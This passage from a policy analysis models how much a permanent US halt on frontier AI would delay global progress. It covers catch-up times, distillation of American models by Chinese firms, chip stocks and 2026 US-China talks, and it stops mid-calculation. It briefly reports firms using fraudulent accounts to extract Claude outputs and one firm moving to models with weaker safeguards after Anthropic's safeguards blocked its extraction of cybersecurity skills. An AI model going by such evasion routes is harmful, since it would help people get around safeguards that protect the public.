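This comparison depends on the follower being as weak as the one in Gan's fitted model. The share of compute that the United States must keep in capability research rises with the square of the follower's speed, so if China could move at half the American pace, that share would be 12.5%.

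### What would widen the lead

Governments can lengthen the catch-up time by hindering China's own research, for instance through chip controls, or by reducing diffusion through better security. In the constant-speed version, a small percentage cut in China's own research adds that percentage of the raw lead to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lead were four months and the catch-up time still twelve, cutting diffusion through security would add twice as much time as an equal percentage cut in research through chip controls. With an eight-month lead, it would add half as much.

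Gan tests larger changes in the accelerating version:

| Change | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of China's research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Speed of China's own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |

On these figures, halving diffusion looks like the best measure. In Gan's scenario, it would let the United States halt for 15.2 months without losing its lead. The modelled chance of an AI catastrophe would fall to 18%, compared with 29% for a 12-month halt with no such measure. Both probabilities assume a 75% risk at full speed, a figure the AI Futures Project chose as an example.

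The ranking reverses for the global delay. Halving diffusion adds less than half a month to the 30-month delay from a permanent halt, because diffusion ends anyway once China has caught up. Cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter adds more than four months, because China then has to make all the remaining progress at the lower speed. Slower growth in Chinese compute would add even more, which is why control of the chip supply matters so much for a larger coalition. A government should therefore put security first if it mainly wants to stay ahead, but give more weight to chips if it wants the world to have more time.

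The AI Futures Project gives another reason to improve security during a halt. It points out that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman systems right after the companies build them. The group thinks slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI than racing would. This effect can't appear in Gan's model, which holds the rate of diffusion constant.

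### Theft, and sources of progress other than compute

Knowledge often arrives all at once, rather than in the steady flow Gan assumes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could take much or all of the American lead "overnight" by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. The catch-up time would then be close to zero, and an American government that had counted on it being a year would have to end the halt at once or accept that China had caught up.

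The global delay is less sensitive to theft. If China stole the complete American frontier on the day of a permanent halt, the fitted follower would start from the Automated Coder at month 0 instead of month 12. It would still need capacity to rise by about 14, and would reach TED-AI at month 47. The theft would save twelve months of catching up but bring TED-AI only one month closer, because the follower has the least compute in those early months.

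A stolen method could do more damage than a stolen model, because it could also speed up the thief's later research. Lawfare cites the transformer, the design behind current language models, which Google published in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, and the design also made OpenAI's later research more productive. If a theft brought China level with the United States and also doubled the speed of China's research, the global delay would fall from 30 months to 18.

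Gan's model does not represent this kind of gain separately. Research capacity in the model grows only with compute and with help from AI itself, not with better data or with researchers who change countries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relies on compute even more heavily. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and finds that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, it projects that AI will be able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

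The paper calls that assumption contestable because it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster without more chips. The objection applies less to Gan's model, in which better AI models can speed up research tenfold on the same compute. But Gan's model assumes that both countries get the same help from equally capable AI. If Chinese researchers found ways to get more help from AI with few chips, the delay would be shorter than the model predicts.

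The model also has only one follower. The global delay lasts until the first developer outside the halt catches up, so a second capable country could shorten the delay but never lengthen it. American researchers who joined a foreign company could also shorten it, since they would speed up the company's own research even if it stole nothing.

### Whether the fitted follower resembles China

Most of the 30-month delay comes from one number, the speed of 0.131 for China's own research. Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgement about catch-up time, using no data on Chinese research, and describes the calibration as illustrative. At that speed, China does research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute.

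Measured compute suggests that China is a much stronger follower than the fitted value implies. According to Parrack, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This agrees with Gan's rule that speed varies with the square root of compute. China's pace would then be 0.53 of the American one, four times the fitted value. With that pace and the same six-month lead, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about seven months. China would reach TED-AI at about month 28, so a permanent halt would delay TED-AI by ten months. The United States could halt for just under 20 months, instead of almost 46, and still reach it first.

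Parrack also puts the American advantage in total compute at nine to one. If each country pooled all its compute, China's pace would be one third of America's under the square-root rule. The catch-up time would be about eight and a half months, and the global delay would be 16 months.

Compute ratios could overstate China's ability to work alone. Its companies might use chips less efficiently than American companies do, or they might be good at reproducing known results but slower at finding new ones. The lead could also be longer than six months if unreleased models are counted, and an eight-month lead would fit a one-year catch-up time if the follower moves at a quarter of the American pace. But nothing in Parrack's figures supports a follower as weak as Gan's. Present evidence better supports a delay of 10 to 20 months from a permanent American halt than one of 30 months. If the lead is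 really six months, it also better supports a catch-up time of seven to nine months than one of a year.

The two accounts of China differ on how much of its progress comes from diffusion, which evidence could settle. If China's own research runs at 0.53 of the American pace and China trails by six months, the share is about a quarter. In Gan's fit, it is 81%.

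## How much of China's progress comes from American work

Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress comes from American work, though more is known about how that work reaches China. A halt would end the supply of new American ideas and better American models to copy, but the rest of the flow would continue.

### What a halt would cut off

Chinese companies could keep distilling American models during a halt, because existing models would stay on sale. They could also use transcripts they already hold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. But no stronger American models would appear, so the benefit from both sources would fade over some months.

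American models also help Chinese companies do their research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A halt would leave this help in place.

A halt can't withdraw published research either. It would stop most new ideas from frontier companies, though universities could continue small-scale work unless the law covered them too. Chinese companies would also have a backlog of recent American advances to reproduce, which might last less than a year. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, yet DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the release itself gave competitors the most important information, that the approach worked at scale.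 Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Once the leader has stopped, however, followers have to find out for themselves which ideas fail.

Theft could continue throughout a halt. American companies would stop producing new secrets, but they would still hold model weights and algorithmic secrets, including those of unreleased models, and a thief who failed before the halt could try again. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data.

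The movement of AI researchers between the two countries currently favours the United States. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. If a halt ended the work these researchers came for, more of them might leave and take their knowledge with them.

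### The argument for acting alone

*America First*, an essay published soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, starts from the common claims that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. These claims are in tension, since a company that depends on the leader's models can't easily take the lead when the leader slows. If the copying claim is right, the essay argues, pacing American models alone might slow AI progress worldwide nearly as much as global action would, and much sooner, because nobody would have to negotiate a treaty.

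The essay describes this as speculation, based mostly on social media posts. These include a rough breakdown of the sources of K3's abilities by the researcher Gavin Leech, though the essay questions how confident Leech would be in the numbers. It also acknowledges that Chinese companies pioneered several techniques now central to American models, and notes the lack of a measure of how much of each foreign release is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models".

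Even if a large share of China's progress came from American work, that would not prove that a halt would slow China, because a Chinese model can build on past American work without needing any more of it. For example, every leading Chinese language model descends from Google's transformer, and Chinese developers would still know how to build transformers after a halt.

The essay also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would deprive foreign companies of models to copy, which would preserve the American lead. But an American company would still reach each milestone almost as early, so the global delay would be close to zero.

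A real halt would do more, but it would match a deal with China only if China could do almost no research of its own. In Gan's equations, a permanent American halt delays TED-AI by 30 months even with diffusion at 81%. The AI Futures Project thinks a deal with China could gain years or even decades.

### What each side has observed

Most of the public evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic, which counts the exchanges with Claude that it traces to Chinese companies. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The counts in September were much higher.

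| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Z.ai | None reported | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

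The US government goes further than Anthropic. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

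The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they don't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. Some of their details also look wrong. For example, their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until late September 2025.

China's government rejects the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. The second point has some support. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

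In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February, Nathan Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the exchanges, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful. He concluded that this data could meaningfully improve MiniMax's and Moonshot's models but was not crucial, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible.

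Later counts weaken that part of his case. DeepSeek's July count was 80 times as high, for two weeks alone, and at Lambert's rate the September counts add up to roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, however, and beyond the first few billion tokens, the amount collected is a poor guide to how much it helped. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic says that its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

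### Where distillation enters training

Lambert's stronger argument, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on worked examples. In the last main stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distilled data is most useful as worked examples for fine-tuning. It contributes little to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

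Distilled examples can still give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes other ways to get started. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 using only reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do. The researcher suspects that they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. If the researcher is right, losing distillation would raise Chinese companies' costs and slow them somewhat, but would not stop them.

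The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because a model that has seen no distilled worked examples may still have learned during pretraining from the many American model outputs on the internet. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, repeatedly called itself ChatGPT.

### The case of Kimi K3

*Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that K3 also identified itself as Claude, about 15% of the time. Lambert explains that models pick up such phrases when they learn to predict distilled reasoning text that contains them. This is good evidence that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but the 15% does not measure how much those outputs contributed.

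The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had any effect on K3, which Moonshot announced only 37 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, nearly all of them to Opus, a weaker line of models than Fable. The only attempt to extract data from Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai. In five weeks, Moonshot could have added some Fable data to the last stages of K3's training, but it could not have pretrained a new model on that data. So even if the agencies are right, Fable contributed little or nothing to the large pretrained model underneath K3.

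The older Claude models remain a possible source for distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and suggests that its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a model that large. K3's Epoch score also lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to Fable.

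Moonshot credits K3's improvement largely to new architecture and says the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. Lambert traces one of the changes, a design called Kimi Delta Attention, to academic work published in late 2024. He takes K3 as proof that Chinese companies solve many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Moonshot's 2.5 figure also reflects better training data, some of which may have come from Claude, so the architecture's share of the gain is unknown.

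Other evidence of original Chinese work is firmer. Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's methods, MLA and GRPO, as signs of great research taste, and Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Companies that develop such methods would still make progress without American help. But Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with the larger advances, including reasoning models and the transformer.

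K3's weakness in cybersecurity may be a clue to how much of its ability came from distillation. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a company can't easily distil that skill from it. If K3 got its programming ability mainly from Fable, its hacking ability should lag behind, and Mowshowitz quotes early testers who found that it does. But K3 does worse on long tasks in general, which could also explain the lag. And Anthropic has found that distillation can improve dangerous skills even when the exchanges hardly touch on them.

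### How large the American share might be

Benchmark scores can't show how much of China's progress comes from American work, because Chinese research and distillation of American models both contributed to the scores. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, a Washington policy organisation, makes this point about the Epoch index. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025.

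Epoch AI has come closest to estimating how much distillation helps. Its evidence, which it calls patchy, suggests that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods responsible.

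Gan's rule that research speed varies with the square root of compute can convert these savings into a rough share of Chinese progress. If distillation lets each Chinese chip do the work of three, it makes progress √3, or 1.73, times as fast and accounts for 42% of that progress. A sixfold saving would account for 59%. Both figures are probably too high, because the savings apply to training a model, and Chinese companies spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs. Help from American ideas would add to the share. A total of between a quarter and a half seems reasonable, while 80% would require almost everything to come from the United States.

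For a six-month lead, the earlier calculations give a global delay of 30 months if about 80% of China's progress comes from American work, 13 to 19 months if about half does, and 10 months or less if a quarter or less does. The likely range for this share therefore implies that a permanent halt would delay global progress by about a year or somewhat more. *America First* is right that a national halt would slow the rest of the world, but it would do so far less than a treaty would.

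The average share of progress that comes from American work may also matter less than the share at the company that relies on it least, because the global delay ends when the first developer reaches the milestone. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology, losing distillation would be a temporary setback that hurts independent companies such as Moonshot most. Large companies have more data of their own, such as ByteDance's video collection. If one of them also had enough chips, its progress could determine how long the delay lasts.

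### A test that could settle it

An experiment could narrow the range by measuring how much more a model improves when trained on outputs from a newer American model instead of an older one. Comparing a model trained on American outputs with one trained without them would not show the effect of a halt, because a halt does not take existing models away.

A laboratory could make two copies of a pretrained Chinese model and fine-tune one on outputs from the best current American model and the other on outputs from the best American model of six months earlier. It would then give both copies the same reinforcement learning and compare their scores. Comparing them before reinforcement learning could exaggerate the newer model's effect, since that training may erase part of the difference.

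Moonshot was gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch index in July, or seven every six months. Access to newer American models would explain about 14% of Moonshot's progress if the newer teacher raised the final score by one point, and 71% if it raised the score by five. The laboratory would have to repeat the test with several teachers, because the strongest model is often not the best to learn from. Lambert says builders of open models have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, which hints that the effect of a newer teacher may be small.

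This experiment would miss stolen secrets and copied ideas. To capture those, researchers could compare how long Chinese companies take to match abilities that anyone could query with how long they take to match abilities that were not open to the public. Mythos Preview is an example of the second kind, but it does not isolate China's own research. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it, and Z.ai still matched its ability to build complete cyberattacks about five months later, but Z.ai had distilled cybersecurity skills from another American company's top model before releasing GLM-5.3.

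### Whether stopping to improve security would lengthen the lead

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could reach superhuman AI with a larger lead if it slowed down and secured its models first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that stopping distillation and China's illicit access to American chips could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It gives no calculation, does not separate the effect of distillation from that of chips, and does not estimate the effect of slowing down.

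In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion doubles the gap that a moving leader keeps, so a six-month lead would eventually become twelve months. The table shows how much the lead would grow in a year if the United States never stopped. It also shows the result if American companies halted for six months, finished the security work only at the end and then resumed at their old speed.

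| Diffusion's share of China's progress at the start | Lead after a year without a halt (months) | Share of the gap left after a six-month halt | Months after the restart until the gap regains its old size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.3 | 31% | 8 |
| 25% | 7.3 | 12% | 30 |

A halt always shrinks the American lead at first. If 80% of China's progress comes from diffusion, better security restores the lead within eight months and then extends it. If the share is 25%, the recovery takes two and a half years, and the race to TED-AI could be over by then. In both cases, companies would have a longer lead if they could make the same security improvements without stopping.

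American companies can probably limit distillation while still releasing new models. Anthropic did both when it made Claude's reasoning harder to copy and began to check some users' identities. Z.ai stopped trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, but it then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. The protection therefore has to cover the whole industry. Even then some distillation would continue, and Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent it while companies sell access to their models.

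Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from a state is harder, and a halt might be worthwhile for that purpose. Arbel and Tokson think the pressure to move fast makes weak security worse. If theft were otherwise likely, the United States would be better off stopping for six months and keeping even 12% of its lead than continuing and losing all of it.

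## What China could and would do without an American frontier to follow

The earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 month delay assumes that China's own research runs at roughly a quarter to a half of the American pace. That range comes mostly from compute ratios, so it depends on how many chips China has and how many of them a single developer can use. The estimate also assumes that Chinese developers would carry on much as before once American companies had stopped, though the Chinese government might decide otherwise.

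### Chips, money and researchers

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies get through every channel and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide.

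| How China gets the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Production by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental from data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item, and the easiest for the United States to take away. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent overseas, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

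Without the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly found in October that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. That is an American advantage in total compute of about seven to one, somewhat less than Parrack's nine to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total.

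A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies and agencies use AI for, also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the agreement means little because the total depends heavily on an assumption. The workloads ChinaTalk identified need only 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

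Chinese companies also have much less money to spend. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion this year. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan, or about $18 billion, in the year to March, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. ByteDance aims to spend about $23 billion in 2026, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. Together, the two Chinese figures are about 6% of the American total. Sales can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

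China is much stronger in talent. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China. But many of them work in the United States, which the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) attributes partly to the larger supply of compute there.

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that even two to four times as many researchers would hardly help China, because they would lack the compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times as fast. A smaller advantage could still matter. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, four times as many would make research about 1.9 times as fast, though the true gain is probably smaller because the model's extra researchers are also better than average. The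 stronger reason to discount China's advantage in people is that American companies can hire from the whole world, including China.

### What one project could gather

National compute totals are misleading because a developer can train models only with the compute it controls. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as all of China.

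Chinese developers have less computing power in total than American ones, and it is split among many companies and sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents now, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

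If the Chinese government merged the country's AI laboratories, the leading project could have several times as many chips without China acquiring any more. In 2025, China held about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, and DeepSeek held barely 1%. In a scenario the AI Futures Project worked through that year, China puts two thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. The group expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

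The same calculation with newer figures goes as follows:

1. China has 1.82 million H100-equivalents on its own territory. Two thirds of that is 1.21 million, or 6% of the world total.
2. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, or 9%. That is 1.4 times as much as the merged project.
3. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the merged project would work at 0.83 of OpenAI's pace.

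China's share of the world's compute is smaller than the one the AI Futures Project used. The merged project still comes closer to the leading American developer than the group expected, because no American developer has gathered 15% to 20% of the world's compute.

The table applies Gan's equations to this example. It assumes that the American halt is permanent and begins the day the Automated Coder arrives, that the raw lead is six months, and that a quarter of China's progress before the halt came from diffusion. It also assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into research and that any merger happens on the day of the halt.

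| Leading Chinese developer | Compute relative to OpenAI's | Research speed relative to OpenAI's | Global delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, using Parrack's ratio | 0.29 | 0.53 | 10 |
| Merged project, but only half its chips are usable | 0.35 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Merged project | 0.69 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Merged project with two thirds of the rented chips as well | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1 |

A merger could therefore cut the delay by more than half. If the project also put all its chips into research, while OpenAI would have used half of its chips to serve customers, the delay would disappear. China might manage this without shutting down its existing AI services. The one-third of China's chips left outside the project would come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's second count puts the minimum for running those services at 431,000.

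A project assembled this way would get less out of its chips than the total suggests. Nearly half of the legally bought compute comes from H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which are better suited to running finished models than to training. Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their advertised performance. The project would also need the equivalent of 15 Horingers. If the merger took a year, the delay would be between five and six months instead of four.

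The figures are also about a year old, and American compute is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If OpenAI's compute tripled this year while China's doubled, the merged project would have less than half of OpenAI's compute, and the delay would be about six months.

China has built some shared infrastructure. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in Zhengzhou that belongs to a national computing network. But many customers share that network, so it is not a single project. Graylin describes the Chinese laboratories as commercial rivals that spend far more effort competing than coordinating, and says that the government knew little about DeepSeek's innovations before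 January 2025. He adds that the state can still direct the companies when it sees a critical national interest, and an American halt might well count as one.

### Racing ahead

The Chinese government might treat a halt as its chance to take the lead. It could merge the country's AI laboratories, move chips from public services to research and buy every foreign chip it could get. Chan notes that the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. He compares China's effort to build its own chip industry with the Manhattan Project.

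Yet China has been turning down compute it could have had. The United States now allows Nvidia to sell China H200 chips, which are far better than the H20, under licence. According to Graylin, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy them. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of "a paucity of orders". TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast in August that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips this year.

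China's government would have bought the H200s if it had wanted the best possible AI in 2027. It seems to accept slower progress now in return for independence from American suppliers later. But it made that choice while American companies were ahead and still making progress, and it might choose differently if a year of extra effort could put China in front.

### Continuing at the present pace

Several analysts think that China is not trying to win a race to artificial general intelligence. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers instead want a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and public services. The government's "AI Plus" programme is meant to promote such uses. Graylin compares the United States to a hunter chasing a stag that it may never catch, and China to one living well on hares. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly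 contrasts an American bet on frontier capability with a Chinese bet on adoption.

If these analysts are right, a halt would give the Chinese government little reason to change its plans. Existing AI would serve most of its purposes, and companies might even shift compute from research to deployment. If they halved the share of compute used for research, Gan's equations would give a delay of about 14 months instead of ten.

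But official aims don't reliably predict what every company will do. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving general AI. One ambitious company with enough chips could end the delay, even if the government had other priorities. Once its models surpassed the American ones frozen by the halt, it could also win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and invest the revenue in research.

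It's also unclear how much of the present strategy reflects preference and how much reflects a shortage of chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that publishing models openly lets Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite limited compute. Chan also attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to a lack of chips and capital. If scarcity is the main reason, the strategy could change as supplies grow.

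### Halting too

The evidence that China might also stop comes mainly from speeches and state media. When Xi Jinping launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that AI must stay "always under human control". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to mean this, since an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.

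The Center, a Washington think tank, also suspects the Party fears American models most, because the Party believes it has its own companies under control. This is a good reason for China to want a treaty, but a poor one to copy a halt the United States has already imposed on itself. Once American companies had stopped, the danger the Party feared most would no longer be growing, and the Party would have nothing left to bargain for.

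Shortly before AI talks began in September, Chinese state television set out two conditions for them. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules also bind American companies. An American halt would satisfy the second condition more fully than anything the United States has offered. China might still refuse limits of its own, because meeting the conditions for talks would not commit it to any.

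### The talks of 2026

Talks between the United States and China have so far avoided the question. Trump and Xi held the first of the year's several summits in May, and their governments held a dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Before the dialogue, Bessent, who led the American side, said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

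Later in September, the two presidents agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

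Before the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

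This record doesn't show that China would refuse to halt. The Center for American Progress had urged the American side to ask directly whether China was open to pacing, but neither government has publicly offered to slow its own companies if the other does the same, so Bessent's prediction remains untested. The talks show that both governments can agree on narrow safety measures while they compete, which might make wider ones easier to discuss after a serious incident.

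### How the response changes the delay

The next table compares the responses, with the same assumptions as before. In every row the United States stays halted.

| China's response | Global delay (months) |
|---|---|
| Merges its laboratories and races | 4 (range 1 to 8) |
| Continues at the present pace | 10 |
| Continues, but halves the share of compute that goes into research | 14 |
| Halts on the same day for two years, then resumes at the present pace | 18 |

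A two-year Chinese pause would add only eight months to the delay unless China also stopped buying chips for research, because the stockpiled chips would speed up its work afterwards. If China paused indefinitely, the delay would last until a third country caught up or the American or Chinese government changed its mind.

Most published estimates, including Gan's model and the AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up time, assume that China keeps developing AI. In Gan's model, the Chinese government never merges companies or changes how they divide their compute, but in the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, China races and merges its compute. Parrack treats the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't as an objection to pacing. Only the AI Futures Project's estimate for a deal with China assumes that both countries stop.

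At first, China seems most likely to continue at its present pace, since that requires no new decision and fits what the government has done with the H200. That may change once Chinese companies have the most capable AI in the world, which on the ten-month estimate they would have for about 21 months before TED-AI arrived. The government would then have to judge the risks of models that no American company had built first.

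## Whether firms, researchers and chips would move abroad

Gan's model has only one follower, so every delay calculated so far depends on how fast Chinese companies progress. A halt might create a second follower if an American company took its best models to a country that had not halted and resumed work there. That company would start at the frozen frontier, so it would lose only the months it needed for the move, plus whatever time it lost afterwards by working with fewer chips.

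### What one moved laboratory would change

Suppose that a tenth of American frontier research compute resumes work abroad a year after the halt begins. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI had 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. A tenth of that is 610,000, or 35% of what OpenAI had. The example also assumes that:

- The halt begins on the day the Automated Coder arrives, and the moved laboratory has that model's weights.
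- One laboratory controls all the moved compute and puts the same share of it into research as OpenAI would have done.
- Its compute keeps growing as fast as American compute would have grown without a halt.
- Research speed varies with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model.

The delay then follows from the same rule as before:

1. The laboratory works at √0.35, or 0.59, of the American pace.
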